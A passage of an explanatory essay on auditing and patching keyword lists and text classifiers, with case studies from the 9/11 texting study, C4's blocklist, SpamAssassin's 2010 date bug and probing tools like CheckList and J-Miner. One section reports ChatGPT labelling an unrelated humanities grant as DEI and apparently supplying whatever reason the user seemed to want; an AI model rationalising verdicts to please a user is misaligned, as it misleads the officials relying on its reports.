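Cynthia Pury, a psychologist who studies courage, then opened the same messages in a spreadsheet to look for signs of it. The spreadsheet showed each message on its own line instead of the totals that LIWC reports. Pury quickly noticed one message that appeared thousands of times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*. The message, an instruction to reboot a computer, included the word "CRITICAL", which is on LIWC's anger list.

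In *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, Pury (2011) counted 16,624 anger words in about 280,000 text messages. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) came from nearly identical reboot messages to a single pager. The first arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. about 46 were arriving every five minutes. Total traffic fell from the afternoon onwards, so the reboot messages made up a growing share, reaching about a sixth of all text messages at the end of the period.

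The correlation between time of day and anger words per message was 0.84 with the alerts included and 0.20 without them. Even without the alerts, anger words rose from 0.019 to 0.039 per message after the first attack, then stayed roughly level. The section *2.3.9 Dirty* of the social research textbook Bit by Bit therefore goes slightly too far in describing the apparent increase as completely eliminated.

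The original researchers, Back, Küfner and Egloff, replied in *Automatic or the people?* (2011). According to Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, they conceded that the alerts had distorted their findings for anger, but not for sadness or anxiety.

The anger list, like the frustration pattern in Claude Code, could track a trend only if its false-alarm rate held steady. The rate rose for hours, and the researchers mistook that rise for a change in the public mood. Counting the matches for each entry would have put "critical" at or near the top of the anger words, and reading ten of the messages it matched would probably have shown that they were false alarms.

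Pury recommends checking a sample of each keyword's matches in context and looking for repeated mistakes. A search for exact duplicates could have missed these messages because each one contained a different time. Replacing numbers and machine names with a placeholder before searching would group them.

### "Negative" words in company reports

Entries can also fail because they come from another field. Finance researchers used to measure the tone of company documents with the negative words in the Harvard dictionary, a list developed for psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) applied the list to 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They judged each word by its usual meaning in business and found that 73.8% of the matches came from words that aren't negative in finance.

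They diagnosed the problem by ranking the entries by their share of all matches. The table shows some of the most common ones:

| Entry | Share of all "negative" matches | Usual meaning in an annual report |
|---|---|---|
| tax | 4.83% | An ordinary expense |
| costs | 4.61% | Ordinary spending |
| loss | 3.77% | Bad news |
| capital | 3.62% | Money to run the business |
| board | 2.13% | The board of directors |
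| foreign | 1.68% | Operations abroad |
| vice | 1.52% | Part of "vice-president" |

The list had 4,187 entries, including different forms of the same word, but the 30 most common accounted for almost 59% of the matches. Most long lists are similarly lopsided, because a few words in any language are very common and most are rare. Someone who inherits a list of thousands of entries can therefore check those that produce most of the matches in an afternoon by starting with the most common.

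Words such as "tax" and "costs" appear in nearly every report, so including them in the negative list mostly added noise and made real differences in tone harder to detect. "Mine" did more damage because it was the most common "negative" word for coal and precious-metals companies, which used it to describe their business. It made up more than a quarter of the negative matches in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines. A researcher who found that negative reports predicted poor returns might therefore have found only that mining shares had done badly. Similarly, "cancer" ranked tenth among the "negative" words for drug companies.

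Loughran and McDonald wrote a replacement list of 2,337 words by examining every word that occurred in at least 5% of the reports. They then tested both lists against the companies' share prices in the days after each report came out. When they sorted the reports into five groups by their share of Harvard words, they found no pattern in the returns. When they used their own list, they found a strong pattern, with lower returns for reports that had a larger share of negative words. The relationship was still weak for individual reports, with a correlation of −0.021, compared with −0.004 for the Harvard list.

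They could also make much of the Harvard list usable without deleting any words. They gave less weight to words that appear in many reports, using a factor of log(*N* ÷ *dfᵢ*), where *N* is the number of reports and *dfᵢ* is the number containing word *i*. A word found in every report gets a factor of log 1, which is 0, so it no longer counts. They also reduced the effect of repeating a word within a report. With this weighting, the two lists generally gave similar results. The factor is less suited to a word like "mine", which could keep a fairly high weight because it is common in one industry but rarer elsewhere.

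Even the new list has entries worth checking. "Critical" accounts for 0.73% of the list's matches in full reports but 1.63% in the section where managers discuss the results, probably because companies use this section to describe their "critical accounting policies", a standard phrase that doesn't indicate bad news.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

A list can treat some groups of people much worse than others, and a ranking of its entries may not show this. C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a collection of web pages that developers have used to train language models, including Google's T5. Its creators deleted every page containing any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms, which was originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions.

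Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with and without this step. The list had removed just under 8% of the pages (about 30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the text, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest. This is a predictable weakness of a flat list, because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word and a single match removes the page.

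Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The remaining 69% may still have included harmful pages, since the list also targeted hateful and otherwise offensive language.

Dodge and colleagues next checked which groups of people the removed pages mentioned. Pages mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed, more so than those mentioning racial or ethnic identities. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the removals in this small sample did fit the list's purpose.

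The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was written in:

| Estimated variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The model learned from tweets and census data, so it can mislabel a page, and it can't identify the page's author. Part of the explanation is that the list includes slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves without giving offence.

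This difference shows up only when someone calculates the removal rate for each group separately. A total count of false alarms would barely reflect it, because only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English. If the list removed 42% of the pages in that dialect, it deleted roughly 185,000 of them, well under 1% of everything it removed.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to build such collections. Some later developers kept the word list but applied it differently. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that looks for listed words in a page's web address and weights them by severity, alongside a blocklist of 4.6 million websites. With this filter, a medical article that mentions sex only in its text would no longer match the word list.

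### The Enola Gay and the humanities grants

Tracing an error is much harder for people who can't see the list. In early 2025, the US Defense Department ordered the armed forces to remove online material that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The Associated Press obtained a database of more than 26,000 images marked for removal. Its article *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) reported that the vast majority concerned women and minorities, but that some seemed to have been marked only because of a single word.

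Photographs of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, were on the list, apparently because of its name. The list also included pictures of service members with the surname Gay and of a dredging project where an engineer had that name. Another picture on the list showed biologists, and its caption said they were recording the weight, size and gender of fish.

These explanations are plausible guesses. Copp and colleagues could not account for some other removals, such as a picture titled "Minnesota brothers reunite in Kuwait". Without the search terms, an outsider can't tell whether an overlooked keyword matched that picture or someone chose it by mistake.

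A court case about research grants provides better evidence because it made public both a keyword list and a chatbot's classifications. The judge's ruling, McMahon (2026), *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes how the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit created to cut spending, selected the grants. One of them, Justin Fox, first searched the grants' short descriptions for keywords. His spreadsheet had a tab called "Detection Codes", with terms such as "tribal", "native", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay".

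Fox later turned to grants that the agency's own staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He pasted the grant descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no followed by a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it.

With the keyword list, an outsider can search the descriptions for "melting pot", find every grant that the term could have caught, and argue about whether the term belongs on the list. But the terms alone don't show, for example, whether "native" also matched "alternative". An outsider also can't reproduce the final selection from the list, because Fox and his colleague sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants" according to what Fox admitted were subjective views.

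The ChatGPT spreadsheet gives a verdict and a reason for each grant. One project was a history of how the plastics industry had persuaded American cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced city officials, and added "#DEI". None of the keywords that McMahon lists appears in the passages quoted from the project's description, so the error can't be traced to a word. The stated reason doesn't show an outsider what caused this absurd verdict either.

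The explanation doesn't help much, because the prompt asked for the verdict first, so ChatGPT wrote its reason after answering "Yes". McMahon reasonably suspected that it was supplying whatever reasons the user seemed to want, but testing this would take experiments with altered descriptions, like those researchers use on other opaque models.

A keyword list is no easier to check than a chatbot if its owner keeps it secret, and the government didn't disclose either one voluntarily. It first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keywords or AI, and produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered a fuller record. The agency's acting chairman, whose name was on the cancellation letters, testified that he hadn't known about the use of ChatGPT. The spreadsheets have been public since March 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the groups that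 sued.

In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step", but according to SDNY Blog, McMahon rejected that description because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

### Complaints that score zero

Some misses can be traced to a single entry. For example, "Thanks for nothing, this charger is terrible" scores only 1 on the complaint list, because "thanks" subtracts 2 from the 3 points for "terrible". A table of each word's contribution to the score shows the cause immediately.

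But "I have waited three weeks and nobody answers" scores 0 because it contains none of the five entries, so the error can't be traced to any entry. Reading the list wouldn't reveal that customers write messages like this. Dodge and colleagues make a similar point about C4, where hateful or lewd pages could stay in the corpus because they contained no listed word.

The only way to find such misses is to read texts that the list didn't flag. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study never did, and so had no idea how much they were missing. Reading all 9,500 unflagged messages would take too long, but a random sample is enough for an estimate:

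1. Draw 500 of the 9,500 unflagged messages at random and have someone label them.
2. Suppose that 8 turn out to be complaints, which is 1.6% of the sample.
3. Apply that share to all the unflagged messages: 0.016 × 9,500 = 152, or about 150 misses.
4. Divide the complaints that the list found by the estimated total: 350 ÷ (350 + 152) = 0.70.

The list's estimated recall is therefore about 0.70. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 8 complaints, and another random sample might easily contain 5 or 12. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of complaints runs from about 0.7% to 3.1%, or 66 to 297 misses, which puts recall between roughly 0.54 and 0.84. That range rules out a recall of 0.95 but is too wide to show whether last week's changes to the list helped.

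A larger sample narrows the range slowly. If the company labelled 2,000 messages and found 32 complaints, the estimate would still be 0.70, with a range of about 0.62 to 0.77. Even if a sample of 500 contained no complaints, the list could still plausibly have missed up to about 57, which would put the recall at 0.86.

Labelling mistakes have a large effect because real complaints are rare among the unflagged messages. If the person reading the sample wrongly marks just 1% of the harmless messages as complaints, that adds about 5 to the true 8, which raises the estimate to nearly 250 misses and lowers the apparent recall to 0.59. Having a second person check the 13 supposed complaints takes a few minutes and removes most of this error.

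The sample also suggests words to add. Eight missed complaints are too few to show every way customers complain, but if three of them mention waiting, the list probably needs more words about waiting.

### Misleading weights in learned tables

Each word's contribution is just as easy to calculate for a learned linear model, which also adds up word weights. The weights are harder to interpret, though, because each one depends on what else is in the model, as Lipton warned.

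Suppose that "customer" and "service" always occur together in the training texts, once each. The program can then learn only their combined weight. Weights of +1 and +1 give every training text the same score as weights of +3 and −1, so the texts can't show which set is right. With the second set, a reader of the table would conclude that "service" is a sign of a satisfied customer. A new message that contains "service" without "customer" would gain a point under the first set and lose one under the second.

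Many training programs penalize large weights, which tends to divide the total evenly among words that always appear together. This avoids the strange negative weight but can make a ranking of the entries misleading. Ten such words may each have a small weight and rank low, even though their combined weight determines the outcome.

The words don't have to occur together every time. Suppose the company trains a model on messages that include many server alerts, and "status" appears mostly in those alerts. The model might learn a weight of +2 for "critical" and −2 for "status". "Status critical. Backup status critical." now scores 0 and correctly passes. But if the other weights match those in the handwritten list, "Terrible service, and what is the status of my refund?" scores 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the model misses a complaint.

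The table of contributions correctly shows that "status" lowered the score, but not that the word got its negative weight by cancelling out "critical" in computer alerts. Deleting "status" would let the classifier catch this complaint, but it would also bring back the false alarms from those alerts.

The same difficulty affects the detector of AI-written comments, whose creator found that some features became redundant when combined with others. Learned weights can also reflect the subject of the training texts, as with "footballer" in Wahde and colleagues' classifier. To reduce this risk, the detector's creator had language models write new comments for the same code files that the human comments came from.

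Before trusting a learned weight, an editor can look for training texts that contain the word without the words it usually appears with. If "status" appears in 400 alerts and only 3 customer messages, the editor can infer almost nothing about customer messages from its weight.

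## Changing an entry and checking what else changes

Once the company knows that "critical" causes more false alarms than any other entry, the obvious patch (a change made to correct a known error) is to lower its weight from +2 to 0. That will also change the scores of messages nobody has complained about, but with a weighted list, the editor can work out exactly which ones.

### Which texts a change can affect

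Suppose the editor lowers the weight of entry *k* by *d*. A text loses *d* points each time the entry occurs in it, so its new score is

*s′(x) = s(x) − d · cₖ(x)*

If the text doesn't contain the entry, *cₖ(x)* is 0 and the score stays the same. If it does, the score falls, so a text that was below the threshold stays below it. A flagged text loses its flag only if its new score is below *t*, which happens exactly when

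*t ≤ s(x) < t + d · cₖ(x)*

Raising a weight by *d* removes no flags, and it adds one to a text *x* exactly when *t − d · cₖ(x) ≤ s(x) < t*.

For "critical", *d* is 2 and *t* is 3. A message that contains the word once will lose its flag if its old score was 3 or 4, and one that contains it twice will lose it if its old score was from 3 to 6. "Critical parts missing, terrible service" drops from 5 to 3 and keeps its flag. The editor can search old messages for "critical", select those with scores in these ranges, and read them all before releasing the change. The same ranges identify the future messages that the old list would have flagged and the new one will not.

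### The patch to "critical"

It's better not to judge a patch on the messages that exposed the problem. Suppose that people label all 10,000 messages from the following month and find 500 complaints. The list again flags 500 messages, 350 of them correctly. Setting "critical" to 0 removes 90 of those flags, 70 from harmless messages and 20 from complaints (these numbers are invented, like the earlier ones):

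| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 500 | 410 |
| False alarms | 150 | 80 |
| Misses | 150 | 170 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

One of the 20 lost complaints is "Critical fault, unit broken". It used to score 4, with 2 points from each listed word, and now scores 2.

F1 improves slightly, but the company may not care about F1. The patch removes 3.5 false alarms for each additional complaint it causes the classifier to miss, so it is worth making only if a miss is less than 3.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. For a company that considers a miss three times as bad, the patch is barely worthwhile.

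The other 9,910 messages kept their labels, so they don't affect the comparison. If the patch were as likely to remove a right flag as a wrong one, the 90 changes would split roughly 45 to 45, and a split of 70 to 20 would almost never happen by chance. A patch that corrected five labels and made three wrong would be much harder to judge.

### Other ways to fix the same error

Setting the weight to 0 treats "critical" as worthless, but some customers do use it when they complain. The table compares other patches on two alerts and two complaints, ignoring capitals:

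- Backup alert: "Status critical. Backup status critical."
- Fan alert: "Disk status critical, fan broken."
- Fault complaint: "Critical fault, unit broken."
- Refund complaint: "This is a critical problem and I want a refund."

| Change | Backup alert | Fan alert | Fault complaint | Refund complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, flagged | 4, flagged | 4, flagged | 3, flagged |
| Lower "critical" to 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
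| Lower "critical" to +1 | 2 | 3, flagged | 3, flagged | 2 |
| Count "critical" once per message | 2 | 4, flagged | 4, flagged | 3, flagged |
| Replace it with "critical fault", +2 | 0 | 2 | 4, flagged | 1 |
| Add "status critical", −2 | 0 | 2 | 4, flagged | 3, flagged |
| Raise the threshold to 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The exception for "status critical" is the only patch that gets all four right. Exceptions work well when the harmless use has fixed wording, as computer alerts usually do. But they can still cause misses. For example, "The screen says status critical and the unit is broken" is a complaint, and the exception lowers its score from 4 to 2.

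Requiring a phrase works better when complaints are worded predictably and harmless uses vary. Counting a word only once per message helps when repetition is the main problem, as in long or automatic messages. It affects only messages that contain the word at least twice.

Lowering a weight suits a word that is weak evidence in all contexts. The right weight also depends on whose messages the classifier sorts. The Apache SpamAssassin project advises medical organisations to lower the scores of rules about drugs, and mortgage brokers to lower those of rules about debt. It recommends that users count how often a rule matches their own spam and legitimate mail before changing its score. If the rule for "!!!" in the subject line matched 300 spam emails and 3 legitimate ones, a user could reasonably double its score.

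Raising the threshold is a poor way to fix one bad entry. At a threshold of 5, every message that used to score 3 or 4 loses its flag, including all those whose only listed word is "terrible". Raising the threshold makes sense when many entries cause the false alarms, or when the company changes its mind about how serious a miss is. Even then, the company will probably need to review some weights, because an entry that used to trigger a flag alone may no longer do so.

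### When an edit has wider effects

The calculation depends on the classifier adding up fixed weights. Many practical lists have other features that make the effect of an edit harder to predict.

Some classifiers check their rules in order and stop at the first match. Suppose one rule labels messages containing "broken" as complaints, and the next labels messages containing "thanks" as harmless. Swapping the two rules changes the label of "Thanks, but it arrived broken" from complaint to harmless, although neither pattern has changed. SpamAssassin adds up scores instead, but order still matters in parts of its settings. An instruction to take a website off a list works only if it comes after the entry that added it.

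Negation can reverse the effect of an edit. If a rule flags messages that contain "broken" but not "status", deleting "status" makes the rule flag more messages. In SpamAssassin, the "status" part could be a separate hidden rule, which has no score and doesn't appear in the report on an email. Setting a hidden rule's score to 0 still switches it off, and this can change the result of any visible rule that uses it.

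When exceptions have their own exceptions, the effect of adding a word reverses at each level. Adding a word to an exception removes flags, while adding one to an exception to that exception brings flags back. People can lose track of this, and so can language models. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an invented law on certifying spacecraft, with exceptions nested three levels deep. The model wrongly rejected 7 of 68 cases. Telling it to consider each exemption independently reduced the wrong rejections to 4 but led to 20 wrong approvals, so accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. The researchers' company sells a rule engine as an alternative, and most of the original failures had disappeared when they repeated the test a month later. The experiment is still a good example of a sensible correction that caused more errors than it fixed.

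Refitting a learned model can change every weight. In the earlier example, "status" had a weight of −2 because it cancelled out "critical" in server alerts. If someone deletes "critical" and retrains the model, there is no "critical" weight left for "status" to cancel, so the weight of "status" may rise to about 0. The score of "Terrible service, and what is the status of my refund?" would then rise from 2 to 4, and the message would be flagged, even though it never contained "critical". That happens to be an improvement, but the editor couldn't have predicted it from the deleted entry.

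In all these cases, the editor can still run the old and new versions on stored messages and list every label that changes, but has no simple condition that also covers unseen messages.

### Patches written for one message

A patch may fix only the message that prompted it. Suppose the list misses "I have waited three weeks and nobody answers", so the editor adds "waited three weeks" with a weight of +3. The new entry won't match the next customer's message, "still waiting after a month".

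Adding a hundred entries like this would lengthen the list from 5 entries to 105. If each new entry caught one extra complaint every 20 months and one harmless message every 10 months, together they would add 5 correct flags and 10 false alarms a month on new messages. Recall would rise from 0.70 to 0.71, and precision would fall from 0.70 to 0.69.

Automatic patching has the same problem. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) used a language model to patch rules. When the results weren't checked on held-out texts, F1 on the fixed-format categories fell from 74.2 to 63.2, though it rose on the others. With the check, F1 on the fixed-format categories reached 83.5.

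Hospital laboratories have found a way to add thousands of patches without undoing earlier ones. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes the method, which grew out of difficulties maintaining a medical program in Sydney. When an expert sees a wrong conclusion, they add an exception to the rule that produced it and leave the rule itself unchanged. The program stores the case that prompted each rule, and the exception must be based on a difference between the new case and the stored one.

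Richards illustrates this with animals. One rule classifies any animal that croaks as a frog, and the program has stored the frog that prompted the rule. The rule then misclassifies a toad, which also croaks, so the expert adds an exception based on, say, the toad's short back legs. The stored frog doesn't have short back legs, so the program still classifies it as a frog.

Lists built this way can grow to thousands of rules. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a system for commenting on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney grew from about 200 rules to about 2,000 in roughly four years of use. The largest list in a later commercial version has about 16,000, and adding a rule typically takes a minute or two. (Paul Compton, one of the method's developers, owns shares in the company that sells it.) For one list of 3,000 rules, experts spent about 28 hours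 adding rules in the first year and at most about 10 in each later year. This suggests that many corrections carried over to new cases, although the experts may also have become less keen to make corrections.

These programs mainly read laboratory values, which are much more uniform than customers' messages. Checking the stored cases also prevents errors only on cases someone has already seen. If a new frog has short back legs, for example, the program will call it a toad. Richards adds that when rules use other rules' conclusions, changing one concept can change others.

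### The SpamAssassin date rule

On 1 January 2010, SpamAssassin began adding more than 3 points to almost every email because of the year in its date. The rule responsible, FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, was supposed to catch spam with a date far in the future. It searched an email's date for this pattern:

`/20[1-9][0-9]/`

The pattern worked until 2010. It matches "20", then a digit from 1 to 9, then any digit, so it covers every year from 2010 to 2099.

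The rule's score depended on which other kinds of test the filter's owner had switched on. Romero (2010), in *Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam*, lists the four possible scores as 2.075, 3.384, 3.554 and 3.188. If the rule added about 3.5 points, an email needed only 1.5 more to reach the default threshold of 5.0. Nobody had changed the rule's weight, but its count had gone from 0 to 1 in nearly every email, so any such email that would otherwise have scored between 1.5 and 5 became "spam". Sebenste (2010) posted the report on an email that scored 5.2, with 3.4 points from the date rule and the rest from a subject line in capitals.

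A program had chosen the high score automatically, according to *SAY2K10 Doh* (jmason.ie, 2010), by the developer who fixed the rule. Such a program fits the scores to a collection of existing emails. In emails sent before 2010, the pattern presumably matched little except spam, so a high score would have looked justified.

The mistake was no secret. Lee Maguire had noticed it about 14 months earlier, and the rule's public wiki page warned that it would start matching legitimate dates on 1 January 2010. The developer had changed the "1" in the pattern to a "2", so that it started at 2020:

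`/20[2-9][0-9]/`

But he forgot to copy this change from the development version to version 3.2, the stable version people were using, and nobody else noticed.

Users found the problem by reading the score reports. *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010) is a first-hand account by one user, who noticed that a legitimate email had an unusually high score. Of that score, 3.2 points came with the explanation "The date is grossly in the future", although the date was correct. He looked up the rule in the program's files, saw its pattern, and wrote to the users' mailing list at 00:57 GMT on New Year's Day. He switched the rule off by adding one line to his own settings, `score FH_DATE_PAST_20XX 0.0`.

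The project sent out the corrected rule later that day. The developer estimated that 2% of legitimate email was marked as spam in the first 13 hours of the year. *NOTICE* (O'Shea, 2010), the project's official announcement, puts the update at about 19:00 UTC, so either the estimate covers a period that ended before the update or the two accounts use different time zones.

Even then, the correction reached only computers that downloaded new rules. On Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, automatic rule updates were off by default, so its maintainers prepared corrected packages, as recorded in *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later*, a bug report by Lysis. A volunteer tested one of them with emails dated 2009, 2010 and 2020, and the maintainers waived their usual seven-day wait. Another volunteer found that the new file had no effect until he restarted his mail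 scanner. In April, one user still had the faulty rule because his server wasn't set up to fetch Ubuntu's updates.

Red Hat, which sells another version of Linux, took much longer. ritz (2010) filed its bug report, *SpamAssassin new year 2010 issue with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX 0.0*, on 4 January. A maintainer replied within hours that no new package was needed because users should be updating their rules every night. Those updates were off by default on Red Hat too. In December, a user pointed out that Red Hat was still distributing the faulty rule, and a corrected package came out in July 2011.

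The new pattern would have failed in the same way in 2020, but the developer expected the rule to be gone by then. The rule was also redundant, because SpamAssassin had a better one for dates in the future. He concluded that having many simple rules is risky without careful vetting, and that the scoring program shouldn't give a simple rule so many points unless a person has checked it.

### Releasing a change

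A small company doesn't need elaborate software to avoid most of this. Before and after each change, its editor can take these steps:

1. Write down the old and new versions of the entry, the date, the reason, and the message that prompted the change.
2. Run both versions of the list on old messages and read every message whose label changes, or a random sample if there are too many.
3. Run the new version on a file of stored test cases, each with its correct label.
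4. Count false alarms and misses on held-out texts.
5. Save the previous version where someone can restore it quickly.
6. After the release, send a few test messages through the live classifier.

The note in step 1 can go beside the entry, since most formats allow comments. For "critical", it might read "4 December: lowered from +2 to 0 because of server alerts". Without the note, a later editor who sees customers writing "critical fault" may restore the old weight and bring back the alerts.

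Step 2 matters because totals can hide a lot of changes. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) examined two revisions to a program for testing video models. Both would have passed a check that accuracy hadn't fallen, yet one changed 11 test labels and the other 214.

The stored cases in step 3 should include the message that prompted each earlier patch, and some that the patch was not supposed to affect. If "Critical fault, unit broken" is in the file, the patch to "critical" fails, and the editor has to choose a different patch or deliberately accept the loss. Invented messages are useful too. Running an email dated 2010 through the stable version of SpamAssassin in 2009 would have shown that the rule matched it. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that automates such checks for learned classifiers. It records how the accepted version labels a fixed set of texts and can block a new version that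 does worse.

Held-out texts become a less reliable test the more an editor reuses them. An editor who tries thirty patches on the same 500 messages and keeps the ones that help will keep some that helped only by luck, so the company should label a fresh batch from time to time.

After testing, a new entry can run at a near-zero weight before its full release. SpamAssassin gives rules whose names begin with "T_" a default score of 0.01, so their matches appear in the reports but almost never change a result. The company could likewise give "waited" a weight of 0.01 for a month and read the messages it matches before deciding how much it should count.

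## Repairing an opaque learned model

Suppose the company replaces its complaint list with a fine-tuned neural network, and the network also flags the server alert "Status critical. Backup status critical." With the list, an editor could lower the weight of "critical" and work out which other messages the change could affect. The network has hundreds of millions of weights, and no single weight represents how strongly "critical" suggests a complaint. It also has no written prompt that someone could try rewording. The company has to find out what the network is reacting to, choose a way to change the network, and test the result on other messages.

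### Finding the pattern with test messages

The network may be reacting to "critical", to the repetition, or to any report that something has gone wrong. Someone can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time (these results are invented):

| Test message | Network's label |
|---|---|
| Status critical. Backup status critical. | Complaint |
| Status normal. Backup status normal. | Not a complaint |
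| Status red. Backup status red. | Complaint |
| Backup failed at 02:14. | Complaint |
| Backup completed at 02:14. | Not a complaint |
| It is critical that this arrives by Friday. | Not a complaint |

On this evidence, the network seems to classify every fault report as a complaint, even when a machine sent it. A repair aimed only at the word "critical" would therefore leave most of the error in place.

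Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of probing into a routine in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a tool called CheckList. Its users write templates that generate many test sentences, of three types:

- Simple sentences with an obvious label.
- Pairs that should get the same label, such as two sentences that differ only in the name of a city.
- Pairs where the score should move in a known direction, for example because one has an insult added at the end.

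"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" tested commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three misclassified nearly every sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a separate trial, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built a fixed set of such tests for hate speech, *HateCheck*, with 3,728 short posts covering 29 situations. In one, the writer quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Most of the four classifiers they tested flagged many of these posts, much as a word list would.

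Behavioural tests don't require access to the network's internals, but somebody has to think of each test. People are bad at listing possibilities from memory, as King and colleagues found with keywords.

### J-Miner: a scorecard for a neural network

Another approach is to look for a short rule that gives the same answers as the network. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, did this for classifiers made by fine-tuning small language models, mainly the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Their method has four steps:

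1. At each position in a message, convert the network's internal state into the vocabulary words that it most resembles.
2. Pool these words into one set for the whole message, leaving out the names of the labels.
3. Find the 16 words whose frequency differs most between the messages that the classifier labels one way and those that it labels the other way.
4. Fit a weight for each word so that the total reproduces the classifier's labels as often as possible.

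The result is a scorecard, *z = b + Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ*, where *cⱼ* is 1 if word *j* is in the message's set and 0 if it isn't, and *b* is a constant. It predicts one label if *z* is above 0 and the other if not. Gao and colleagues call the share of held-out texts on which the scorecard and the classifier agree its fidelity. For comparison, they fitted a second scorecard in the same way to 16 words that literally occur in the texts:

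| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Fidelity, internal words | Fidelity, literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| IMDb reviews | 94.5% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment | 90.5% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 75.0% | 66.3% |

On average, the 16 internal words reproduced 88.8% of the classifier's decisions, and a single word reproduced 76.7%. Always guessing the more common label would reproduce 50% to 57%, so the sarcasm scorecard explains rather little.

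The classifier's mistakes matter most for repair. It made 281 on the held-out texts for these six tasks, and the scorecards repeated only 66.2% of them. About a third of the time, then, someone who consults the scorecard about a known error will find that the scorecard doesn't make it. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's, the scorecards still repeated 63.7% of the mistakes, so most of the agreement on errors probably comes from texts that would mislead any rule using the same clues.

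The scorecards also look more like word lists than they are, because an entry's word occurred in the text only 9.8% of the time that the entry was active. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the entry "amazing" was active at "soooo". An editor who saw "amazing" in the scorecard would naturally assume it meant that word.

The entries do point to words that affect the classifier's score. When Gao and colleagues deleted the words at which the strongest entry was active, the score moved in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often, on average, than after random deletions. In one comment labelled toxic, the entry "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words reversed the classifier's decision, while deleting "won" and "best" didn't.

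Editing the scorecard doesn't repair the classifier, because the scorecard only approximates it. The company could instead replace the classifier with the scorecard and a smaller network that predicts from the text which entries are active. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this combination agreed with the original classifier on 91.1% of texts. When they also trained the smaller network to match the final labels, agreement rose to 93.3%, but the network predicted the 16 entries less accurately, so the entries were a less faithful account of the reasons for each label.

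### Label Forensics: when only the labels are visible

Some classifiers are available only through a service that returns just a label. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what such a classifier's labels mean. They had a language model write sentences around words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and grouped the sentences by the label the classifier gave them. They then generated variations on each sentence to see how far its meaning could shift before the label changed. A language model then proposed a short description of each label based on the most stable and typical sentences.

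For five public classifiers, 92.24% of newly generated sentences received the intended label. The descriptions of the labels, which this figure does not measure, are much less reliable. Those for an emotion classifier were good, with "joy, cheerfulness" for joy and "fear, danger" for fear. But nobody could predict the label from a spam filter's descriptions, which were "irrationality, trustlessness" for spam and "brightness, cleanliness" for everything else, or from "fulfillment, prerequisites", which described attempts to get round a language model's safety rules.

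Du and colleagues also examined a classifier on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that had no documentation. The sentences for one label were mostly critical and those for the other mostly favourable, so it probably classifies sentiment. Knowing that helps someone who has inherited an undocumented model, but it wouldn't explain why a classifier labels one particular backup alert a complaint.

### Adding examples and retraining

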